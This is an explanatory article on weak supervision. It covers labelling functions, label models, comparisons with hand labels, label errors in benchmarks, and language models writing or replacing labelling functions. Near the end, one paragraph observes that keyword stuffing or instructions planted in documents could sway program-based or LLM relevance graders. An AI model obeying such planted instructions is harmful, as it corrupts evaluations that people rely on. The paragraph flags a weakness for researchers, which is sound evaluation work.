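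Modelling the first few dependencies between labelling functions improved the film-review classifier's ROC-AUC by less than half a point. ROC-AUC is the chance, out of 100, that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Modelling more than a handful lowered the score by up to 4 points on one task and 8 on the other, compared with ignoring dependencies. Using correlations learned with Bach and colleagues' method also made the results worse. Rühling Cachay and colleagues suspect that the labelling functions were nearly independent, and note that more complex models often need more data. Modelling a few strong duplicates seems worthwhile, but going much further seems risky. The researchers recommend comparing label models on a small hand-labelled validation set, which brings back some of the hand labelling.

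A better algorithm wouldn't remove the underlying ambiguity. In Snorkel's ten-function example, the votes would fit equally well if the copies were always right and the five good functions all shared some unrelated mistake. Structure learning favours explanations with few correlations, but that preference comes from the method and not from the data. Varma and colleagues give a smaller example with two correlated functions, where only one has a direct link to the true label and no number of votes can show which. They exclude such cases by assuming that every function has a direct link to the label.

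### Better or worse than chance?

Agreement rates determine the size of each rescaled accuracy but not its sign, so the algorithm in *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* (2023) leaves the signs to a separate step. Fu and colleagues' version of that step keeps whichever of the two possible sets of rescaled accuracies has a non-negative sum. Suppose three functions have accuracies of 90%, 30% and 20%, which rescale to 0.8, −0.4 and −0.6. These add up to −0.2, so the rule reverses all three signs and estimates the accuracies as 10%, 70% and 80%. The label model then counts every vote from the best function as evidence for the opposite label, even though the true average accuracy is 47%, only just below half.

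*Embroid* (2023) makes a stronger assumption, that every function is better than random. Here the estimated accuracies would then be 90% for the best function, which is correct, but 70% and 80% for the two bad ones. The best function disagrees with each of the others more often than not, which is a sign of a problem, but you can't tell from the votes which side is wrong.

A few hand labels can settle the signs of the accuracies because, as Fu and colleagues point out, the sign of one determines all the others. Checking the 90% function on five examples would give the right sign 99% of the time. For a 60% function, that falls to 68%, which is a concern for preference data, where functions are often close to chance.

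### Errors that leave no trace in the votes

In the earlier gene example, two functions wrongly voted +1 on "gene A is not associated with disease B", and the third abstained. If the label model estimates that each of those two functions is 80% accurate, it gives +1 a probability of 94%. A sentence that does report the link would get the same votes, and therefore the same probability. Adding another million sentences would not help the model distinguish the two cases, because their votes would still be identical.

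When every function abstains, the label model can use only the overall class balance, which is 50% if the classes are equally common. The end model may still classify such an example correctly, as it did with the magnesium sentence, but there are no votes to check its answer against, so somebody has to read some of the examples. Two methods from 2025 include this step on a small scale.

### Confidence intervals for labels

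The method in *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* doesn't assume that functions err independently. It estimates each function's error rate from 100 randomly chosen hand-labelled examples. It also uses the unlabelled data to count how often each function abstains and how often it disagrees with the majority.

Many different assignments of label probabilities would fit these figures. For any group of examples, such as those that a label model rated at least 90% likely to be plus, the method finds the smallest and largest share of pluses that the figures allow, and this range is the confidence interval. If it ran from 50% to 70%, the team would know that the labels for that group were badly overconfident.

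The hand labels are essential because you can't tell how accurate two functions are from how often they disagree. If they disagree on 10% of the examples, their error rates can't differ by more than 10 points, but those rates could be 5% and 15% or 85% and 95%.

When the method allowed for one standard error in its estimates, the intervals contained the true share in every experiment. The researchers also measured calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual proportions, for different label models on eight datasets. It averaged 0.29 for majority vote, 0.26 for Snorkel and 0.18 for the new method. The new method's lead isn't surprising, because Snorkel had no hand labels to work with. But Snorkel's probabilities were only slightly better calibrated than majority vote's, so the share of positives among items labelled "80% positive" may not be close to 80%.

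The intervals are wide when a group is small or there are few functions. A team can use them to spot a batch of labels that may be bad, but not to find which labels in the batch are wrong. Functions that rarely vote are also hard to assess, since one that votes on 5% of the data will vote on only about five of the 100 hand-labelled examples.

### Repairing the functions

In *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data*, Li, Gilad and colleagues (2025) use hand labels to correct the functions themselves. In one example, a function votes "positive" whenever a product review contains "star" or "stars", so it gets "one star. rather poorly written" wrong. The repaired function votes "negative" if the review also contains "one".

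Their tool, RuleCleaner, finds such repairs in two steps. It first looks for the fewest vote changes on the hand-labelled examples that would give every example enough votes, most of them correct, and leave every function reasonably accurate. Then it adds conditions to the functions, usually tests for a particular word, until the functions produce the changed votes. The new conditions also apply to the unlabelled examples, where Li and colleagues can't guarantee an improvement.

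Accuracy rose on eight of nine datasets. With 40 hand labels, the share of correct labels rose from 71% to 92% on a fake-news dataset. With 20 hand labels, it rose from 60% to 77% on Amazon reviews.

The researchers also tried the repairs with several label models. Before the repairs, majority vote was 68.5% accurate, Fu and colleagues' method 61.9%, Dawid and Skene's 56.6%, and MeTaL, a successor to Snorkel's original label model, 53.8%. Afterwards, all four were between 67% and 69% accurate. With these labelling functions, the three methods that estimate accuracies from agreement had done 7 to 15 points worse than counting votes, and the repairs mainly closed that gap.

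The number of hand labels somewhat understates how many a team would need. In the main experiments, Li and colleagues chose the examples so that the label model had got half of them wrong. A team would have to label more examples to find as many errors. If 71% of the labels are correct, it takes about 70 random examples to find 20 errors. A team can also miss rare mistakes, since one that affects 1% of the data has only a one-in-three chance of appearing among 40 random examples.

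### What "denoised" means

The label model denoises labels by removing much of the random disagreement between functions, but any bias the functions share remains. Suppose every function makes the same mistake on 10% of the examples, and on the rest each is 80% accurate and errs independently. Each function is then 72% accurate overall. Since they are all equally accurate, the weighted vote is the same as the majority vote.

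| Functions | Correct labels | Share of unanimous labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 85% | 25% |
| 15 | 90% | 76% |

Adding functions cancels out nearly all the independent errors but none of the shared ones, so accuracy can't rise above 90%. The label model would also estimate each function's accuracy at 83% instead of the true 72%, because it counts shared mistakes as agreement. With 15 functions, independent errors make full agreement rare except where all the functions share the mistake, so three-quarters of the unanimous labels are wrong. The label model gives unanimous labels its highest confidence.

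## How do the labels compare with hand annotation?

A label model's confidence is a poor guide to how good its labels are. Researchers instead train the same end model twice, once on the merged labels and once on hand labels, and score both versions on a hand-labelled test set. This shows whether the merged labels are good enough to train on, but it doesn't directly measure how many of them are correct.

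### Snorkel's first results

Ratner and colleagues made this comparison on four tasks in the 2017 Snorkel paper.

| Task | Functions | Measure | Merged labels | Hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 33 | F1 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Married couples in the news | 11 | F1 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Abnormal chest X-rays | 18 | ROC-AUC | 72.0 | 76.2 |
| Sentiment of tweets about the weather | 102 crowd workers | Accuracy | 65.6 | 68.8 |

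On the couples task, 11 labelling functions did as well as a crowdsourced training set in which three workers judged each pair of names. Labelling functions also did much better than distant supervision from a database alone, which scored 15.4 on the couples task and 29.4 on the diseases task.

Even with hand labels, though, the models for the first two tasks only reached F1 scores of 47 and 54, so the labels were probably not their main problem. These models were LSTMs, an older type of network that needs far more examples to learn a task than today's pretrained language models. A better model might have gained more from the hand labels. The Snorkel results also relied on some hand labels, because Ratner and colleagues chose the training settings using a labelled development set. They didn't include a model trained on that set alone in the comparison.

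Ratner and colleagues also ran a user study on the couples task. Fifteen researchers who could program in Python came to a workshop to learn Snorkel. They had 2.5 hours to write functions during a seven-hour day of instruction, and one chose not to write any. The study compared their models with models trained on seven hours' worth of crowd labels, or about 2,500 labels at the workers' average of 10 seconds each. The participants' models had an average F1 score of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for the models trained on crowd labels, and eight participants matched or beat hand labelling. Participants' scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7.

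Nobody in the study spent a day labelling, so the hand-labelled side of the comparison is simulated. The task also suits labelling functions, because only about 8% of the pairs are married couples. A random sample of 2,500 pairs would contain roughly 200 couples, which isn't much for an LSTM to learn from, while a function can search the whole collection. The paper's claim that users built models 2.8 times faster appears to come from dividing seven hours by 2.5, which leaves out the time they spent learning the system. The average participant scored 30.4, while Snorkel's developers reached 54.2 with their own functions, so the results depend heavily on who writes the functions.

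### Google's test

Google tried the method on a much larger scale. *Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) reports on two tasks that had hand labels for comparison. One was to find content on a particular topic, and the other to find content that mentioned a certain category of product.

| | Topic | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 10 | 8 |
| Unlabelled examples | 684,000 | 6.5 million |
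| Share of positives in the test set | 0.86% | 1.48% |
| Hand labels needed to match the functions | about 80,000 | about 12,000 |
| Lead of a larger hand-labelled set | 4.6 F1 points (175,000 labels) | 5.1 F1 points (50,000 labels) |

The figure of 80,000 labels is high partly because positive examples are rare. If fewer than one item in a hundred is on the topic, a random sample of 80,000 labelled items contains only about 700 positives.

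Bach and colleagues also included the baseline that was missing in 2017. Their developers had 11,000 hand-labelled examples for the topic task and 14,000 for the product task, which they used while writing functions and choosing training settings. A classifier trained directly on those examples did worse than the one trained on merged labels, which had a 17.5% higher F1 score on the topic task and a 5.2% higher one on the product task. (The product figures don't fit together well, since about 12,000 hand labels matched the functions in one comparison and 14,000 fell short in the other. The two sets may have come from different samples.)

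Most of the benefit came from resources that Google already had. The functions used an internal topic model, tools that recognise names, and Google's Knowledge Graph, which supplied translations of keywords in ten languages. When Bach and colleagues kept only the pattern-matching rules, the F1 score fell to 14% below the development-set classifier on one task and 37% below on the other. A company that has only keywords to start from is therefore unlikely to replace 80,000 hand labels this way.

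The product task also tested what happens when the definition of a category changes. Google had an older classifier for the category, then expanded the category to include accessories and parts. Every old negative label became unreliable, and keeping even just the old positive labels slightly lowered the F1 score. Instead of reusing the old labels, one developer wrote eight labelling functions.

### The same test on public data

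Google's data is private, and academic studies often used their own datasets and functions, so results were hard to compare. *WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) collected 22 public datasets together with the functions people had written for them. For 13 of the classification datasets, it compares weak supervision with training on all the hand labels. Seven of these illustrate the range of results.

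| Dataset | Measure | Best weak supervision | All hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam comments on YouTube | Accuracy | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| Spam text messages | F1 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| Yelp reviews | Accuracy | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| IMDb film reviews | Accuracy | 88.9 | 93.3 |
| Types of question (TREC) | Accuracy | 82.4 | 96.7 |
| Basketball in video frames | F1 | 43.2 | 65.0 |
| How chemicals act on proteins (ChemProt) | Accuracy | 61.6 | 89.8 |

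The weak supervision column shows the best result from more than 80 combinations of label model and end model for each dataset, which favours weak supervision. Even so, it beats hand labels on only four of the 13 datasets, and its lead on the YouTube comments is about one comment in a test set of 250. The gap was wider on tasks that involve marking names and other terms in text. Over eight of these datasets, the best combination averaged an F1 score of 66.5, compared with 84.4 for hand labels.

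A handful of patterns can catch most spam because it tends to contain a few telltale words, but working out how a chemical acts on a protein requires reading the whole sentence. Zhang and colleagues concluded that weak supervision works well only when the labelling functions are already reasonably good, and that a team should check their quality before relying on the method.

### Would a few hand labels do as well?

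These studies all compare labelling functions with thousands of hand labels. In *Weaker Than You Think* (2023), Zhu, Shen and colleagues asked what a team could do with the few hand labels that weak supervision already uses.

"Weaker Than You Think" tested five methods for training on noisy labels on eight of the WRENCH datasets, using RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. The methods were said to need only weak labels for training, but they also used a clean validation set, the hand-labelled examples that developers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Stopping at the right time matters a lot with noisy labels because a pretrained network tends to learn the general pattern first and only later starts to reproduce the labelling functions' mistakes. Without clean labels, it's hard to tell when that happens.

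Zhu and colleagues replaced the clean validation labels with weak labels from the labelling functions. All the methods then did about as well as the functions' raw output or worse, so training a model brought no improvement. Choosing the settings at random worked just as well as using the weak labels to choose them.

Researchers also trained models directly on the clean labels. With fewer than five labels per class, weak supervision still did better. With 10 per class, LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters, did better than one of the best weak supervision methods on three of the four text classification datasets. On the two datasets about relations, 10 to 20 per class were often enough for fine-tuning to catch up. Film reviews are labelled either positive or negative, so 10 per class means 20 labels, compared with the 2,500 that the benchmark supplied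 for validation.

A team can also use both kinds of label by training on the merged labels and then fine-tuning on the hand labels. This helped the simplest weak method most, and it then matched or beat the sophisticated ones. The hand labels helped most when about half of them contradicted the functions, presumably because those examples correct errors the model learned from the functions. But with 50 hand labels per class, starting from weak labels added less than one percentage point on six of the eight datasets.

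This is strong evidence against a lot of the research on noisy labels. It's weaker evidence against labelling functions themselves, because Zhu and colleagues used the functions supplied with the benchmark and worked only in English, where pretrained models are good. They acknowledge that a few hand labels may help less in languages without such models.

### Tasks with more classes

In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) replied that the old datasets were too easy. They first repeated the experiment and got similar results. The table shows the accuracies they measured on five of the datasets, with 5 or 50 hand labels per class. The "functions only" model uses the hand labels just to decide when to stop training.

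| Dataset | Labels per class | Hand labels only | Functions only | Functions, then hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 5 | 76.9 | 86.3 | 82.0 |
| | 50 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 87.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 5 | 76.7 | 84.3 | 91.5 |
| | 50 | 94.7 | 86.8 | 94.3 |
| IMDb film reviews | 5 | 63.0 | 81.9 | 79.4 |
| | 50 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| Types of question | 5 | 60.3 | 66.2 | 81.5 |
| | 50 | 91.1 | 67.8 | 91.0 |
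| Chemicals and proteins | 5 | 42.0 | 51.8 | 57.3 |
| | 50 | 70.7 | 58.3 | 73.7 |

The labelling functions help a lot when there are only 5 hand labels per class. With 50 per class, hand labels alone beat the functions alone on every dataset, and adding the functions to the hand labels makes a clear difference on only two datasets.

Zhang and colleagues then built a new benchmark, BoxWRENCH, from tasks with more classes, rarer classes or a need for expert knowledge. They looked for the crossover point on each task, comparing hand labels alone with the better of the two methods that use functions. On four of six older datasets it was below 200. On the new tasks it was much higher:

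- Banking77 sorts customers' questions to a bank into 77 intents, using 209 keyword functions. The crossover point is above 1,000 labels, which was all the labels available for the comparison.
- Amazon31 sorts product reviews into 31 categories. The crossover point is again above 1,000.
- The legal task is to find eight kinds of unfair term in the conditions of online services. A law student wrote the functions. There were only 200 hand labels, and hand labelling never caught up.

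The combination of functions and hand labels scores highest on these tasks, so the results don't show that functions can replace hand labels altogether. The combination's lead varies a great deal. The legal task is scored by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the classes and so gives rare classes as much weight as common ones.

| Task | Hand labels | Hand labels only | Functions, then hand labels |
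|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (accuracy) | 250 | 57.1 | 75.2 |
| | 1,000 | 84.9 | 86.5 |
| Amazon31 (accuracy) | about 360 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| | 5,805 | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| Unfair terms (macro-F1) | 50 | 17.3 | 35.1 |
| | 200 | 34.9 | 55.8 |

On Amazon31, the labelling functions help very little. Hand labelling needs thousands of labels to catch up, but it is never more than 2.5 points behind. The crossover point can therefore be high even when the benefit is very small.

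Banking77 shows a large benefit at first, but 1,000 labels is only about 13 for each of its 77 classes. That is close to the 10 per class at which Zhu and colleagues found hand labels catching up, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The crossover point also depends on how well the competing method uses its labels. According to *RuleChef* (2026), other researchers had already reached 86% to 87% accuracy on Banking77 with 10 hand labels per class and no labelling functions, using models better suited to small datasets. Those 770 labels gave about the same accuracy as the 209 functions and 1,000 labels in BoxWRENCH.

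The crossover point leaves out the 250 labelled examples that the people who wrote the Banking77 functions could look at. If we count those as well as the 250 used for fine-tuning, the combination took 500 hand labels to reach 75.2%, the same accuracy that 500 hand labels reach alone. The combination would still do better than hand labels alone if a team also used the examples it wrote the functions from as training data.

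The legal task is the strongest evidence for labelling functions. More than 90% of the sentences belong to a single class, so a classifier can be over 90% accurate by always predicting that class. Adding the functions left accuracy almost unchanged (91.4% compared with 91.3%) but raised macro-F1 by 21 points, which means the model got much better at recognising the rare classes. A random sample of 200 hand-labelled sentences would contain only a couple of examples of each of the eight kinds of unfair term.

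### Better functions, and functions used twice

Zhang and colleagues also thought that carelessly written functions had made weak supervision look worse than it is. They rewrote the ChemProt functions with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience. One of the original functions looked for "not" but also matched "notable", and another relied on "induce", which was too general to be useful. Seven of the new functions check how far apart the chemical and the protein are in the text.

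With the rewritten functions, the share of correct labels on covered examples rose from 55% to 63%, while coverage fell from 86% to 81%. The crossover point, measured by F1, doubled from about 800 hand labels to about 1,600, but the gain in accuracy at 800 was small. Combining 800 hand labels with the new functions gave 77.8% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for the hand labels alone. The new functions are most useful to a team with 100 or 200 hand labels, where they add 10 to 12 points.

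Functions can also be reused for a related task. MASSIVE is a collection of requests to a voice assistant in many languages, and Zhang and colleagues had English functions that sorted the requests into 18 kinds. To label the Chinese requests, they machine-translated them into English, ran the English functions on the translations, and trained a Chinese model on the original requests with the resulting labels. The crossover points were above 1,000 hand labels in both Chinese and Japanese, although nobody had written functions in either language. For Norwegian, they assumed that only a fifth of the unlabelled requests were available and filled the gap with translated English ones. The crossover point was above 1,500 hand labels.

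However, translation can also carry hand labels from one language to another. A team with 1,000 labelled English requests could translate them into Chinese and train a model on the translations. Zhang and colleagues instead translated the Chinese requests into English and gave them to a model trained on hand-labelled English. That did worse than training a model in the target language, but it doesn't show how well translating the training requests would work. MASSIVE also contains the same requests in every language, whereas real users in different countries would ask for different things.

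### Errors in the answer key

Every score so far is based on treating the test set's hand labels as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked the test labels of ten widely used datasets. An algorithm flagged labels that disagreed with a trained model's predictions, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers supported it.

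By this measure, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. The rate was 2.9% for IMDb film reviews, 3.9% for Amazon reviews and about 6% for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm didn't pick out.

Of the 725 errors in the IMDb reviews, the workers agreed on the opposite label for only 173. No label had a majority for the other 552. These are probably mixed reviews with no correct answer, so a model that loses points on them hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

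Newer audits have found much higher error rates in some datasets. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 400,000 pages of a benchmark for sorting scanned documents. Its labels originally come from an archive of documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Annotations that require more skill can have even more errors. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports errors in about 42% of the 275 validation items in FOLIO, a set of English sentences translated into formal logic. Correcting FOLIO and a second dataset, MALLS, raised the measured accuracy of leading language models by 11 to 23 points.

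The best reported accuracy on the scanned documents is 98.8%, which is higher than the share of labels that are correct. If the test labels are wrong as often as the rest, a model with that score must reproduce almost nine in ten of the wrong labels. It can do this because the errors follow patterns that also occur in the training set, and because 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in that set.

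A model trained on hand labels can learn the annotators' habits, including their systematic mistakes, and score higher on the test set for repeating them. A model trained on functions learns different habits, and it loses points whenever it is right and the annotators were wrong. The usual comparison is therefore probably somewhat biased towards hand labels. This bias can't explain the 28-point gap on ChemProt, but it could easily account for a gap of one or two points. This could matter for Banking77, since *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) mentions earlier criticism of the accuracy of its labels.

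One remedy is to have several people review a small sample until they agree on the labels. *amc* (2025), which describes a system for sorting astronomy papers, recommends this and says earlier work used about 100 examples. Comparing ordinary hand labels with such a sample shows how often people make mistakes, and it is fairer to judge labelling functions against that error rate than against perfection. Labelling functions can also help with the checking, as they do in the *SALUS* tool for database queries, though evaluating the tool still required 298 manually verified tasks.

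### Which tasks suit functions?

Crossover points are given in numbers of labels, but the cost to a team depends on hours of work. At the 10 seconds per label in Snorkel's user study, 1,000 labels take less than three hours. Writing the 209 functions for Banking77 would take longer than that even at one function a minute, and the 14 people in the user study who wrote functions needed about 17 minutes for each one. But choosing among 77 intents surely takes more than 10 seconds, so the two methods may take about the same time here. For Google's topic task, 80,000 hand labels would take more than 220 hours at 10 seconds each, while the alternative was to write ten functions.

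Expert labels are expensive, but so are functions written by experts, so needing experts changes this calculation less than one might expect. Zhu and colleagues point out that the person writing functions has to know both the subject and how to program. Functions are worth writing when each one replaces a large number of labels. That happens when the class of interest is rare, as with unfair contract terms, when the definitions keep changing, or when an organisation already owns tools that it can turn into functions.

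Hand labels are the better choice when there are only a few common classes and the language has good pretrained models, since an afternoon's labelling may be enough. They are also better when the answer depends on the meaning of the whole text. One dataset can contain both classes that suit labelling functions and classes that need hand labels. In Banking77, questions about exchange rates are easy to spot from keywords, while *RuleChef* gives "beneficiary not allowed" as an example of a harder intent. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020), which introduced the dataset, notes that some intents partly overlap and that individual words don't always distinguish them. A team could write functions for the easy classes and label examples of the hard ones by hand.

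Recent systems mostly combine automatic and hand labels. *Label-Efficient School Detection from Aerial Imagery via Weakly Supervised Pretraining and Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains a model on automatic labels, then on 50 to 100 hand-labelled images to correct systematic errors in the automatic labels. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) describes a program that searches for labelling functions and uses labelled examples to estimate how precise many of them are.

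*Characterizing Online Criticism of Partisan News Media Using Weakly Supervised Learning* (Shivaram, Bilgic and colleagues, 2024) describes a task with most of the features that favour labelling functions. The goal was to find tweets that criticise a news outlet, which make up only about 10% of the tweets that mention one. One function looks for phrases such as "fake news". Another compares the user's politics with the outlet's, on the theory that a committed liberal who mentions a strongly conservative outlet is probably attacking it. Together the functions covered 48% of the tweets with an F1 score of 89%, and a classifier trained on their labels covered all of them with an F1 score of 84%.

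These scores come from a hand-labelled set of tweets. Shivaram and colleagues found some of them by using the functions, so the set contains more tweets that the functions recognise than a random sample would. It also has equal numbers of critical and uncritical tweets, which raises the share of flagged tweets that are critical, compared with data where critical tweets are rarer. Suppose the classifier finds 84% of the critical tweets in this set and 84% of the tweets it flags are critical. If it makes errors at the same rates on ordinary data, where only one tweet in ten is critical, just 37% of the tweets it flags will be critical.

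## Can language models write the functions, or replace them?

Most of the cost of labelling functions is the time that experts spend writing them. A language model can take over some or all of that work, and for classification tasks there are three ways to arrange it:

- Prompted functions: a language model answers a question about each example, and the answer counts as one vote among others.
- Generated functions: a language model writes labelling functions as code, and the code labels the examples without any further help from the model.
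- Direct labelling: a language model labels every example itself, and nobody writes any functions.

Direct labelling is the simplest of the three methods, and current models do it about as well as careful people on many tasks. The other two are worth the extra work only if they are cheaper, more private, easier to check or more accurate.

### A prompt as a labelling function

Smith, Fries and colleagues proposed prompted functions, which use a language model to label data, in *Language Models in the Loop* (2022). Instead of writing a function that searches YouTube comments for the word "subscribe", an expert can write a question, such as "Does this comment ask people to follow a channel?" If the language model answers yes, the function votes "spam", and otherwise it abstains. The question also catches comments that ask for followers without using the word "subscribe". A label model then merges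 the votes from all the prompts with any from ordinary code.

The drawback is that every prompt has to run on every example, so running ten prompts on 100,000 comments requires a million answers. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ScriptoriumWS*, also object that you can't debug or edit a model's answers the way you can a program.

A more recent version drops the separate questions and takes a majority vote across several models. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) does this for harmful social media posts about US elections, treating each model as an independent annotator.

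### Functions written as code

ScriptoriumWS generates functions with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. (The paper first appeared at a 2023 workshop, so its results say little about today's models.) The basic prompt describes the task in a sentence, gives the first line of the function and explains what to return. One of the resulting functions for YouTube comments comes down to this:

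```python
def is_spam(comment):
    for word in ["subscribe", "like", "share", "comment", "watch"]:
        if word in comment.lower():
            return "spam"
    return "not spam"
```

The prompt allowed the function to abstain, but it never does, and it would mark "I like this song" as spam. The table compares functions from the basic prompt with the hand-written ones in the WRENCH benchmark. The figures are averages per function, in per cent.

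| Dataset | Coverage, hand-written | Coverage, generated | Accuracy, hand-written | Accuracy, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam comments on YouTube | 17.0 | 59.2 | 82.6 | 64.6 |
| Spam text messages | 0.7 | 81.5 | 97.3 | 89.7 |
| IMDb film reviews | 23.6 | 89.4 | 69.9 | 59.5 |
| Yelp reviews | 18.3 | 71.6 | 73.1 | 73.6 |
| News topics | 10.3 | 30.5 | 81.7 | 56.5 |
| Married couples in the news | 4.2 | 100.0 | 58.6 | 80.7 |

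Coverage rose on all six datasets, but accuracy fell on four. The higher accuracy on the married-couples dataset is less impressive than it looks, because if about 8% of the pairs are couples, as in Snorkel's user study, a function that labelled every pair "no" would be right 92% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also tried keeping the labels from the hand-written functions and using the generated ones only for examples those functions didn't cover. Every example then had a label, but the end model barely benefited. Averaged over five label models, it gained about 4 F1 points on the text-message and couples datasets and 1 point of accuracy on Yelp, and lost up to 2 points on the other three datasets. An end model can already classify many examples that no function covers, so extra coverage helps little if the added labels are poor. Adding expert rules or labelled examples to the prompt had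 no consistent effect.

EXPONA, the automated search in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, uses a newer model, GPT-4.1, but only for about a third of the functions. Given a task description and a list of labels, GPT-4.1 writes up to 20 functions based on keywords and simple patterns. Up to 20 more are small classifiers that use word frequencies, and another 20 use embeddings from BERT, an older pretrained network. The classifiers learn from hand labels, between 18 and 1,800 per dataset, and abstain when they aren't confident. EXPONA uses the same hand labels to estimate each function's accuracy, discards any function whose estimate is below 90% of the best in its group, and generates replacements.

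On eleven datasets, the functions covered an average of 98.9% of the examples. The end model, which used both the functions and a few hand labels, had an average F1 score of 76.9. A small network trained on the hand labels alone averaged 72.7, still higher than two earlier systems that have a language model write all the functions, Alchemist (70.4) and DataSculpt (62.0).

In one Yelp review, a customer complains that a business has closed to the public while its storefront still lists opening hours. None of the keyword functions from Alchemist or DataSculpt voted on the review, because it contains no phrase like "terrible" or "rude staff". EXPONA's classifiers correctly labelled it negative.

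### Programs that judge search results

The most thorough test of functions written by a current model comes from research on search engines. Assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) grade how well a passage answers a query, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (devoted to the query and containing the exact answer). In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write programs that assign these grades.

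Opus is given the query, NIST's definitions of the grades, how common each grade is, some graded passages for three other queries, and five ungraded passages for this one. It writes a Python program that checks whether each passage is on the subject, contains some answer, contains the exact answer, and is mainly about the query. A fixed formula turns these four yes-or-no results into a grade. The program can match words, split sentences, read dates and compare the passage with others retrieved for the same query, but it can't call a language model. Opus writes three programs independently, and the final grade is the average of their grades, rounded down.

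For the query "when was the salvation army founded", one program looks for a sentence that contains a word for founding and either 1865 or 1878. All three programs give a 3 to a passage stating that the Salvation Army was founded in London's East End in 1865. Another passage mentions only that the organisation adopted its name and a military structure in 1878. The programs give it 1, 0 and 1, and the average rounds down to 0. NIST's assessors gave the two passages the same grades, 3 and 0.

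The table compares how well the programs agreed with NIST and how well Claude Sonnet 5.5 did when it read the passages itself. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In the last two columns, the models also saw 16 of NIST's grades for each query.

| Collection | Programs | Sonnet | Programs, 16 labels | Sonnet, 16 labels |
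|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages, 2019 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Web passages, 2020 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Web passages, 2021 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Web passages, 2022 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Web passages, 2023 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| News articles | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| COVID-19 papers | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Without labels, the programs match Sonnet on the first three collections, but Agichtein and colleagues used those three while designing and piloting the method. On the other four, the programs match Sonnet on one and do worse on three. Sonnet also did significantly better on the 2022 passages when it graded them one at a time instead of in long lists. So the programs are roughly as good as a strong model on short web passages, and clearly worse on long documents with detailed search requests.

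On the first three collections, adding 16 human labels per query raised agreement by 0.10 to 0.17, and more than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. The labels also reduced the share of 2019 and 2020 passages graded 3 by NIST that the programs gave a 0, from more than a quarter to less than 9%. The labels presumably show the model how the assessors separated the grades in practice, which the written definitions don't fully specify.

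But the researchers picked these examples by their grades, which a team starting from scratch wouldn't know. When the researchers instead used the top three passages from a standard keyword ranking, agreement hardly changed. A team might have to label far more than 16 passages to find good examples, especially in the news collection, where only 3.5% of the documents are relevant.

Writing the three programs costs between $0.17 and $0.49 per query, and they then grade each passage in about two milliseconds. Sonnet is also cheap because it can grade up to 100 passages in one request, so the programs only become cheaper at about 200 to 350 documents per query. On the web passages in the study, Sonnet cost 5 to 9 cents per query and the programs cost 17 or 18 cents. Without labels, the programs cost less than Sonnet only on the news articles and COVID-19 papers, where they were also less accurate.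 At 10,000 documents per query, Sonnet would cost roughly 30 to 50 times as much as the programs.

The method depends on having rules written for each query, since a single program for all queries did little better than chance. It also depends on having a strong model to write them. Programs written by GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), agreed with NIST much less (0.34 to 0.49 on the first three collections).

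Agichtein and colleagues didn't test the programs against attempts to fool them. One obvious method is keyword stuffing, which means packing a page with search terms. A meaningless passage that repeated "Salvation Army founded 1865" would probably get a 3 from the program above, because it would contain everything the program checks for and little unrelated text. Anyone who can read a published program knows which words to include. Search terms or instructions planted in a document can also influence a language model's grades.

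### Labelling every example directly

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compares people and language models on tasks from 14 political science studies. For each study, 13 models and three doctoral students labelled the same 100 texts using the same written instructions. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. Crowd workers agreed with the students substantially less often. The models disagreed with one another mostly on texts that people also disagreed about. Clearer instructions increased agreement among the students and between the students and the models.

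The three students were the paper's authors, and they drafted the instructions with GPT-5.5, one of the models tested. This could have made the instructions easier for models to follow, but the main findings also held in three studies where the researchers used the original instructions.

Good labels matter mainly because of the classifier they produce. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Human labels cost about 8 cents each, and GPT-5.2's cost a tenth of a cent. A classifier trained on about 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels did considerably better than one trained on 3,800 human labels, and its labels cost roughly a tenth as much in total. Much of the advantage may come from having more than six times as many labels, which the lower price makes possible.

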